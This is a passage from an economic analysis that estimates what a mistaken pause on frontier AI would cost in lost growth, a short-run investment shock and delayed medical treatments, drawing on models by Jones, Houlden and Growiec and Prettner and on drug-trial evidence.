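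The discount rate also matters less when γ is higher. With log utility (γ = 1), raising the yearly discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the cost of delaying 10% growth from 8.0 to 2.6 years of consumption. With a γ of 2, the same change lowers the cost only from 0.72 to 0.60 years.

Curvature also explains why the dollar total for lasting fast growth had no limit. Economists often derive the discount rate for money from the formula

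discount rate = impatience + γ × growth rate.

With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the formula gives the familiar 3% discount rate. With growth of 13%, it gives 14%, because people getting rich that quickly have much less use for later dollars. The total loss is then finite. An estimator who converts money into utility should discount the utility for impatience alone, because applying the 3% rate to it would count the falling value of money twice.

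### Two reasons the loss could be larger

A fixed ceiling on utility may be unrealistic, because new products may raise it. Houlden mentions an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that an unlimited fortune buys a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are now better medicines, foods and electronics. The calculation with a γ of 2 would be reasonable if AI mainly gave people more of what they already have, but it would understate the loss from waiting if AI invented things that no amount of money can buy today.

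Jones's formulas also assume that everyone has average consumption. With a γ of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth of the average as to an average person. A delay would therefore do much more harm than the formulas imply if AI would have raised incomes in poor countries, and less if most of the gains would have gone to people who are already rich. Growth is becoming more concentrated. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. An estimator can account for income differences by calculating the loss separately for each income group and then adding the results.

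### What acceptable-risk results say about delay

Jones studied how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. People sometimes use the result as evidence about the cost of a pause, but it doesn't estimate how much growth a pause would lose.

In the simplest model in Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma", society chooses how long to run a powerful AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% extinction risk then equals the gain from 10% growth. A year of life starts out worth six times consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With log utility (γ = 1), the ratio rises slowly, so society runs the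 AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second model, society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a γ of 2 and 1.9% with a γ of 3. Unlimited wealth would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives.

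In this model, the future is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person without AI and 341.7 years with it. The acceptable risk is the difference as a share of the larger number, or 16.7 / 341.7 = 4.9%. This percentage is small because extinction would destroy so much, and it doesn't mean that AI is worth little or that a pause would cost little. The 16.7 years of consumption are worth about $1,600 trillion.

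The 4.9% threshold also comes from a comparison with never having AI, whereas a pause only delays it. A one-year delay forgoes 0.65 years of consumption, far less than never having AI would. Under the cost–loss rule, a one-year pause that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 0.65 / 341.7, or about 0.19%. This threshold would be about 0.7% with log utility and 0.11% with a γ of 3.

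### Houlden's model with pauses

Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, but leaves this out of the models. Houlden's extension adds the option to wait, along with 2% growth while AI is switched off. This growth makes AI less valuable, because society gets richer without it. With nearly logarithmic utility, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth under AI, society runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

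Houlden then considers a six-month pause before society switches on an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Safety research during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves expected well-being only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the value of the future rises by 3.27%. For cases where the pause does more harm than good, Houlden mentions losses of around 0.4%.

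The 0.4% loss is the cost of waiting minus the benefit of greater safety, because the model assumes that the danger is real and that the pause reduces it. It therefore doesn't measure the cost of a mistaken pause. Estimating that cost requires setting the danger to zero, both with the pause and without it.

Houlden also calculated the best pause length if each year of waiting lowered the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and society either had low curvature or cared a lot about the future. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the program had sometimes returned an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. The post still includes the old table, which understates the number of cases in which pausing is worthwhile.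 The correction doesn't apply to the six-month results.

### The 0.28% threshold

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion than Jones. In their baseline case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, the curvature of utility is 1.5, and the discount rate is 3%. A planner acting for all of humanity would accept AI only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) With log utility, the planner would accept a risk of 45%.

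Curvature only partly explains why the thresholds are so strict. The economists set the value of life at zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published thresholds match a world in which people already consume about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, these people have 99.5% of the maximum possible utility. AI can add at most the remaining 0.5%, so hardly any risk of extinction is worth taking.

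This also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would value one more year of life at about $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones's paper. The table shows the baseline case with only this value changed, so that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, as Jones assumes.

| | Growiec and Prettner's baseline | Same case with Jones's value of life |
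|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | About 430 times yearly consumption | 6 times yearly consumption |
| Highest acceptable extinction risk | 0.28% | About 16% |
| Cost of a one-year delay | 1.5 years of today's consumption | 1.5 years of today's consumption |

The acceptable risk rises more than fiftyfold, while the cost of a delay stays the same. The value of life determines how much people would lose by dying, but in a mistaken pause of this kind nobody dies, and people only get richer later. A delay could therefore be very expensive even with a threshold of 0.28%.

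Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a further limitation, which also applies to Jones's paper. Both papers use a single number to represent both how quickly extra income loses value and how strongly people dislike gambling with their survival. Someone might refuse almost any risk of extinction and still care a great deal about becoming ten times richer. That person would have a low acceptable risk and a high cost of delay. Changing that number alone cannot produce this combination in either paper's formula.

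## Estimating the immediate shock to investment and markets

The estimates of lost growth assume that everyone who wants a job has one, with or without the pause. A sudden halt could make that false for a year or two. If companies cancel data centers, builders and chip workers may sit idle, some borrowers may default, and falling share prices may lead people to spend less. The output lost while workers are idle is separate from the growth lost later, so an estimator can add the two.

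### How much spending a halt could stop

Bank of America forecasts that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle will invest about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh expects US spending on data centers and related infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that this averages 3.6% of US output a year, more than the railways or the electricity grid took.

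Estimates of AI's share of US growth vary. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment contributes about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That would be more than half of the 2.3% growth the IMF expects for 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about one third.

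Most of this comes from building data centers rather than using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity across the economy, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

A share of growth doesn't show how much output a halt would remove, because growth depends on the yearly increase in spending. If the five companies raise their investment from $795 billion to $1.08 trillion, the increase equals about 0.9% of the roughly $31 trillion in US output. A halt that froze investment at the 2026 level would remove that 0.9%. If the companies canceled all their investment, they would remove spending equal to 3.5% of output. Both percentages overstate the lost output because they assume all the spending happens in the US and ignore imports.

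A halt to training wouldn't stop all of this building, because companies also need data centers to serve customers. Erik Kratz, an investment manager, told Reuters he expects construction to continue even with new safety rules and thinks credible rules could make long-term projects easier to finance. Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers, by contrast, would stop construction directly.

An estimator should make the same assumption about construction here as for pass-through. An estimate that assumes both a collapse in construction and rapid catch-up is inconsistent, because canceled data centers can't supply the compute needed to catch up.

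### Why imported chips matter

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. When an American company buys a $100 million shipment of servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100 million. The purchase itself therefore doesn't change US GDP, and neither would canceling it.

US technology spending remained strong in the last quarter of 2025, but the IMF found that the spending's high import content offset much of its effect on GDP. The United States and China together accounted for more than 75% of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an account of the IMF's October outlook in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报.

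Imports cancel out worldwide, because one country's import is another's export, so much of the loss missing from the American figures would show up in Asia. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier (凤凰网). When the IMF raised its growth forecasts, it raised them especially sharply for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). The fund's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said that world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 but would have grown by only about 4.6% without AI-related products (AFP, *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy*, 2026).

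### Idle workers and stranded equipment

Canceling a data center frees the people and materials that would have gone into it, so society loses output in the short run only to the extent that they stay idle. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) criticizes commentators who estimate what growth would have been without data-center construction by subtracting that construction from actual growth. This assumes everything else would have stayed the same, but builders and investors would have found other things to do.

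The IMF's October outlook describes how AI companies compete with other industries for construction services, land, energy and skilled labor. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to lift overall inflation. A halt would lower these prices, which would help other buyers and give the Federal Reserve more room to cut interest rates. Cheaper borrowing would encourage companies and households to spend elsewhere.

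These offsets take time. An electrician can move from building a data center to building a hospital within weeks, but a factory that makes AI chips can't easily make anything else. Interest-rate cuts also take many months to have their full effect, and central banks may hesitate to cut rates while oil prices keep inflation high.

Chips can lose value even while idle, because newer ones outperform them. Suppose a company has $100 billion of chips that will be useful for five years. If they sit idle for one year, the company loses about $20 billion of use. If it can rent them to customers for half of what they are worth for training, it loses only $10 billion. An estimate of lost growth may already include what those chips would have produced, in which case adding the $10 billion would count the loss twice.

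When a data-center company defaults on a $1 billion loan, the lender loses what the borrower keeps, so the default itself is a transfer. It becomes a loss to society if creditors spend years in court or if frightened banks stop lending to sound businesses. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, says the largest cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash. Smaller companies look more vulnerable. During the October market turmoil, bonds of the data-center operator CoreWeave fell, and two Australian data-center companies suspended plans to go public, according to 凤凰网.

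### Why falling share prices mostly repeat other losses

A share is a claim on future profits, so its price falls when investors expect those profits to be smaller or to arrive later. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026), in *One Quadrillion Dollars*, give an example that shows the connection. They suppose that AI permanently raises US productivity by 50%, which adds $15 trillion a year. At 5% interest, this income is worth

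$15 trillion / 0.05 = $300 trillion.

Suppose a pause delays all of it by a year. Its value today falls to $300 trillion / 1.05, or about $286 trillion. The $14 trillion drop is the discounted value of the $15 trillion that people don't receive in the first year, so adding the drop to the lost income would count the same loss twice.

A fall in share prices is an imperfect measure of the loss from a pause. Shareholders receive only part of AI's benefits, and a share can also fall because profits move to a competitor. Some AI shares may also be overpriced. In Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes AI as "probably a bubble", though he also expects it to raise productivity substantially. If prices would have collapsed anyway, a pause may bring the collapse forward without causing much of the loss.

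Falling share prices can still reduce output, because people who feel poorer spend less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would cut US consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. The estimator should count the output lost through this lower spending, which is far smaller than the fall in share wealth.

### From canceled spending to lost output

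The following example estimates the first-year loss from a sudden halt. It assumes that companies cancel $400 billion of the $1.08 trillion in spending planned for 2027, that half of the canceled spending would have gone to imports, and that the total value of shares falls by $10 trillion. It also assumes that workers and suppliers who lose income spend less, which adds a quarter to the initial loss, and that redeployed resources and lower interest rates offset half of the resulting total.

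| Step | Effect on US output |
|---|---|
| Companies cancel data-center spending | −$400 billion |
| Half would have gone on imports | +$200 billion |
| Shareholders spend less | −$200 billion |
| Workers and suppliers who lose income spend less | −$100 billion |
| Loss before other activity recovers | −$500 billion |
| Redeployment and lower interest rates make up half | +$250 billion |
| **Loss in the first year** | **−$250 billion** |

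The result is a loss of about 0.8% of US output. If growth would have been 2.3%, it would fall to about 1.5%. If employment fell in proportion, about 1.3 million of roughly 160 million American workers would lose their jobs. Simply adding the canceled spending to the fall in share prices would instead give $10.4 trillion, more than forty times the lost output.

Foreign suppliers also lose $200 billion of exports. With the same knock-on effects and offsets, their output falls by $125 billion. This brings the worldwide loss to $375 billion, or about 0.3% of world output.

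The final offset is the least certain assumption. If other activity offset only a fifth of the loss, US output would fall by $400 billion, and if it offset four fifths, by $100 billion. The loss in a second year depends on how quickly people find other work and whether companies resume building.

### How markets and economists judged a slowdown

Investors first faced the prospect of a slowdown in September, when Amodei and others called for slower progress. On September 14, the next trading day, they sold chipmakers' shares more heavily than those of the big cloud companies. Kratz told Reuters that chipmakers are the most exposed to a slowdown in how fast models improve. But the main US share indexes stayed within about 2% of their record highs, and chip shares were still up nearly 60% for the year.

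This modest reaction doesn't show that a pause would be cheap. Investors were responding to talk, and that same day President Trump dismissed the safety threats as a hoax. Suppose investors expected chip shares to fall by 40% in a halt, but thought the calls had raised the probability of one by only five percentage points. The shares would then have fallen by 2%. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm in Indiana, said he would need to see canceled orders or construction contracts before he believed in a slowdown.

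Markets fell further in October, for several reasons. By the start of November, the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, had dropped 8% from its October 6 peak, according to Kotlikoff's *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026). South Korean shares had their worst week in 18 years. 中财网's *IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长* (2026) attributes the falls in Asia to expectations of higher US interest rates as well as doubts about AI investment, so they can't be treated as the cost of a pause.

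The IMF's October outlook includes a scenario in which AI disappoints investors and they cut their spending. Press accounts of its results differ:

- AFP reports that lower AI investment could reduce world output by 0.4% by 2028.
- 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) reports a fall of 1.1% for the world and 1.8% for the United States.
- 凤凰网 reports that world growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower.

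The lowest figure may leave out some of the damage from falling share prices. The range of 0.4% to 1.1% equals $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion of this year's world output. The worked example gives a smaller loss partly because it assumes companies cancel less than half their planned investment.

The scenario is also an imperfect guide to a pause, because investors who lose faith in AI may abandon it for good. During a pause, investors can expect work to resume, and customers may still want the existing models. But a government halt could hit every company at once, with less warning. The fund stresses that the scenario isn't a forecast, and US Treasury officials consider the fund's overall assessment too pessimistic.

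The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told AFP that any slowdown in the industry "would be felt across the world". She also warned that without safeguards the risks of AI may exceed the opportunities. The fund says a runaway AI program or a devastating cyberattack could destroy confidence. A mistaken pause that happened to prevent such a cyberattack would have a lower net cost.

Other economists expect a milder shock. The research firm Capital Economics said in November that a retreat from AI investment would slow US growth but probably not cause a recession if demand for AI services stayed firm. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the firm reasons that data-center projects take a long time and that technology companies have hired relatively few people. It considers Taiwan and South Korea more exposed.

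Some of the boost may fade without a pause. Goldman Sachs thinks AI's contribution to US growth is nearing its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). If spending would have fallen by $100 billion anyway and falls by $400 billion during a halt, the halt caused only $300 billion of the drop.

### Are trillions in losses small?

Wolfers (2026) argues in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that Americans should be more comfortable with losing their bet on AI. He describes the investment as only a year or two of GDP growth, which is about right for van Nieuwerburgh's yearly figure, since an economy growing at 2.3% takes around a year and a half to add 3.6%. Wolfers compares this with stakes that range from extraordinary prosperity to the possible end of humanity, which he would measure in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He therefore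 thinks trillions lost by investors in 2026 have "too few zeros" to matter much.

If a pause is mistaken, this comparison no longer includes the danger to humanity, only the short-run shock and the delayed benefits. If AI would have raised growth to 13% for ten years, a one-year delay costs $193 trillion, and the $375 billion shock adds only 0.2% to that. Under Acemoglu's much smaller forecast, the delay costs $0.8 trillion and the shock adds almost 50%. Wolfers's point about the zeros therefore holds for a mistaken pause only if AI is as transformative as its supporters expect.

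His argument also fits investors better than workers. A recession harms people who never bought shares, and 凤凰网 notes that a crash in the IMF's scenario would hurt both rich and poor countries. The harm depends on how the loss is spread. Suppose US consumption falls by 0.8%. If everyone loses 0.8%, nobody suffers much. If instead 2% of people lose 40% each and the rest lose nothing, the total loss is the same, but the loss of well-being is about two thirds greater, assuming a utility curvature of 2. Unemployment benefits would reduce this extra harm by spreading the loss among taxpayers, though they wouldn't restore the lost output.

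## Estimating the delay to medicine and science

Workers who lose their jobs in a downturn can usually find new ones, but a patient who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing when it comes. To estimate how many such deaths a mistaken pause would cause, an analyst can take one disease at a time and multiply five numbers:

extra deaths = yearly deaths × share a treatment would prevent × share of progress owed to frontier AI × delay in years × uptake.

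The delay is the length of the pause multiplied by its pass-through. Uptake is the share of patients who eventually get the treatment, usually much larger than the first-year share. As with economic gains that level off, a one-year delay loses one year of the final benefit, unless something better replaces the treatment first.

The third number is the hardest to interpret, but it follows from how much the new models would speed up research. Suppose they would make research k times as fast. During a one-year pause, researchers make a year of progress at the old speed. With the new models, they would have made the same progress in 1/k years, so the pause sets them back by 1 − 1/k years. If the models would make research ten times as fast, frontier AI accounts for 90% of the progress. If they would make it 11% faster, frontier AI accounts for 10%.

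### A worked example with lung cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that lung cancer killed about 1.8 million people in 2022. The table uses that figure and shows each step of the calculation for a one-year pause. The other values are illustrative, and a reasonable person could accept either the low or the high one.

| Link | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
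| Yearly deaths (higher if populations age) | 1.8 million | 2.4 million | 1.3 |
| Share the treatment would prevent among patients who get it | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Share of progress owed to frontier AI | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Delay from a one-year pause | 0.3 years | 1 year | 3.3 |
| Uptake | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| **Extra deaths** | **about 1,100** | **about 130,000** | **120** |

Two analysts who differ by at most about a factor of three on any link reach final estimates that are 120 times apart. Taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 12,000 deaths.

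The full range is too wide if the five judgments are unrelated, because few people would then be at the low end of all of them. Treating the judgments as independent narrows the range to roughly 3,800 to 37,000 deaths. But they are probably related, because a person who expects AI to transform biology will tend to expect better treatments, a larger role for frontier models and faster adoption. Optimists and skeptics may therefore be near the two ends of the full range.

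The second link is uncertain even for drugs that already exist. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that ivonescimab, a new lung cancer drug, delayed tumor growth longer than the standard drug Keytruda did when doctors combined each with chemotherapy, but nobody yet knows whether patients live longer. Many cancer drugs add a few months of life without curing anyone, and life-years are a better measure of their benefit. If 60% of 1.8 million patients each gained three months, delaying the drug by a year would mean losing 270,000 life-years.

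### Which steps AI has shortened

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to market, including a median of 8.3 years of testing in people, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. About 7.9% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years in trials and a success rate below 5%.

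The table lists the steps. The trial sizes and lengths come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Step | Usual length | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a drug | 3–5 years | As little as 12–18 months |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | More drugs seem to pass |
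| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | No clear change |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | No clear change |
| Regulator's review | Often 6–12 months | No clear change |
| Rollout to patients | Years, and longer in poor countries | No clear change |

The best-documented example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years as typical, and Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's current average at 13 months. Shortening the first step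 from four years to 18 months would cut a path of twelve and a half years to ten. The other eight and a half years, about two thirds of the original path, would take as long as before.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) then tested rentosertib on 71 patients for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (11 to 186 for the drug, −116 to 76 for placebo). The trial mainly tested safety and was too short to measure survival, so it can't yet supply a value for the second link of the chain.

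### How AI-designed drugs fare in trials

AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the most widely cited count, by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. The phase 1 rate of about 87% is well above the historical 40–65%, while the phase 2 rate is typical. The phase 2 sample is only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

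*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase 1 success mostly depends on whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI can help design molecules that do. Phase 2 success depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI has not yet made much easier to predict. If phase 1 success rose from 50% to 87% and nothing else changed, companies would get 74% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But some of the improvement may come from the choice of projects. Bender and colleagues argue that AI companies have mostly worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

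More results are coming. A conference analysis cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1. But *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit.

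As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, and the agency should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Takeda's application is based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). The pill also beat a rival drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). Its status as an AI drug is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

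An estimate that counts only deaths would miss almost all of zasocitinib's value, because psoriasis rarely kills. If the drug raised the quality of life of a million patients by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-year delay would lose them 50,000 quality-adjusted life-years.

### Would a pause affect these systems?

Rentosertib and zasocitinib came from specialized drug-design software. AlphaFold, the best-known result in AI biology, is also a specialized tool, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A halt to training frontier models would leave these tools in use, and lawmakers could let companies keep improving them.

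The strongest diagnostic trial also used a specialized system. In Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The results published so far don't show how many deaths this prevents, since some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous.

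General models have also contributed. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, though their patients did not report clearly better health afterwards. Since GPT-4o already existed, a pause on new models would have deprived the clinics only of whatever a better model could add.

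The case for general models is stronger in research. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on the general model Gemini, proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it, although some earlier clues were in print. In mathematics, general models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since settled well-known open problems. A frontier pause would hold back these same general systems, because they can reason about almost any subject.

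The boundary between specialized and general systems isn't always clear. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, a model for redesigning proteins, by training a small version of GPT-4o on biological data. An exemption for specialized systems would protect that model, but its successor might need to start from a new general model. Rules on data centers or chips could also affect specialized systems that a rule on general models would spare.

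Most of the clinical evidence so far is about systems that would remain available during a halt to frontier training. An analyst who attributes a large share of future medical progress to frontier AI is therefore relying mainly on a forecast of what new models will do.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed optimistic forecast. It assumes "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on their own for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He imagines them doing nearly everything a biologist does, from analyzing data to planning experiments and inventing new methods.

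Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often much later than they could have, so he infers that a shortage of talent holds progress back more than the time experiments take. Powerful AI would supply far more talent and so could speed up discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and for each experiment to guide the next.

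He expects cancer deaths to fall by 95% or more. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, but at that rate a century of progress would cut deaths by 87%, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. For his forecast to hold, AI would have to do somewhat more than compress a century of ordinary progress.

Under these assumptions, lung cancer kills 1.8 million people a year, a treatment prevents 95% of those deaths and reaches every patient, AI accounts for 90% of progress because it makes research ten times as fast, and a one-year pause delays the treatment by a full year. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.5 million additional deaths from lung cancer alone, twelve times the high estimate in the table.

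In September 2026, Amodei counted the five to ten years from the present, so he apparently thinks that period has already begun or soon will. If powerful AI is still several years away, his forecast is little help in estimating how much a pause on the next models would delay medicine and science.

### Can trials keep up?

Amodei's timetable requires clinical trials to take much less than 8.3 years. He argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and researchers need huge trials to detect a small benefit. Standard sample-size formulas support this. Suppose 10% of untreated patients die during a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts the rate to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group. If the drug cuts the rate to 5%, they need only about 430. Amodei also notes that regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in nine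 months, and thinks two months would have been enough. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs succeed more often, but researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the disease progresses. Osteoporosis is a good test case because experiments on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so companies must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

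The two arguments are partly compatible. A very effective drug would need a smaller trial, which would be cheaper and quicker to fill, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures, strokes or deaths to occur. They could avoid that wait by measuring something that predicts these outcomes, as bone density does for fractures. According to Teslo, it took 12 years to establish bone density as an acceptable measure, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and unclear. AI could help find more such measures, but it can't make companies share their data.

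The length of a trial also affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted quick substitute measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumors, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. An analyst should therefore expect AI to speed up treatment for blood cancers more than for slow diseases like osteoporosis or Alzheimer's, and should not apply the same delay to all of medicine.

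Bostrom also doubts that death rates will fall quickly when AI systems come close to general intelligence, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach people around the world. Most deaths today are from age-related and other medical conditions, so AI can't reduce deaths much without new medicine. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, for instance because of new bioweapons. He allows that specialized AI could produce a medical breakthrough earlier.

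If a pause delays a drug's discovery by a year, patients get the drug a year later, even when trials are slow. The resulting deaths occur in the 2030s, when they are harder to trace to the pause. At a 3% discount rate, an eight-year wait lowers the present value of those deaths by about a fifth. An analyst who counts deaths only over the next five years would find almost none of them.

A pause does less harm if drugs are already waiting for trials. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Ben Liu, who runs the drug company Formation Bio, thinks discovery is no longer the bottleneck. If he is right, faster discovery mostly makes the queue longer, and the third link in the chain is small until governments make trials easier. Teslo suggests copying Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and where sites can start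 dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Teslo also warns that AI needs data from human trials to predict which drugs will work, so slow trials could hold back discovery too.

### What past delays cost

Researchers have tried to measure the harm from several earlier delays, and their results give some idea of whether the estimates above are plausible.

Before the 1990s, the United States often approved drugs years after Europe did. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) estimates that this delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while keeping out unsafe drugs prevented 5,000 to 10,000. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimates the economic value of the faster approvals that followed and converts it into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years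 gained, against at most 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

The delays in these studies resemble a mistaken pause in that regulators held back useful products to prevent harm. But the drugs already existed, and patients elsewhere were often taking them, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether anyone would discover them. For an AI pause, the largest uncertainty is whether the discoveries would have happened without the pause.

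The American figures also suggest that the middle estimate for lung cancer is rather high. If the 12,000 people who died would each have lived ten more years, the loss is 120,000 life-years, which is close to the lower estimate of what faster approval of all drugs saved in the United States over about a decade. The lung cancer figure covers the whole world, which has more than twenty times as many people, but only one disease. It is plausible only if AI can be expected to produce drugs considerably better than the typical new drug of the 1990s.

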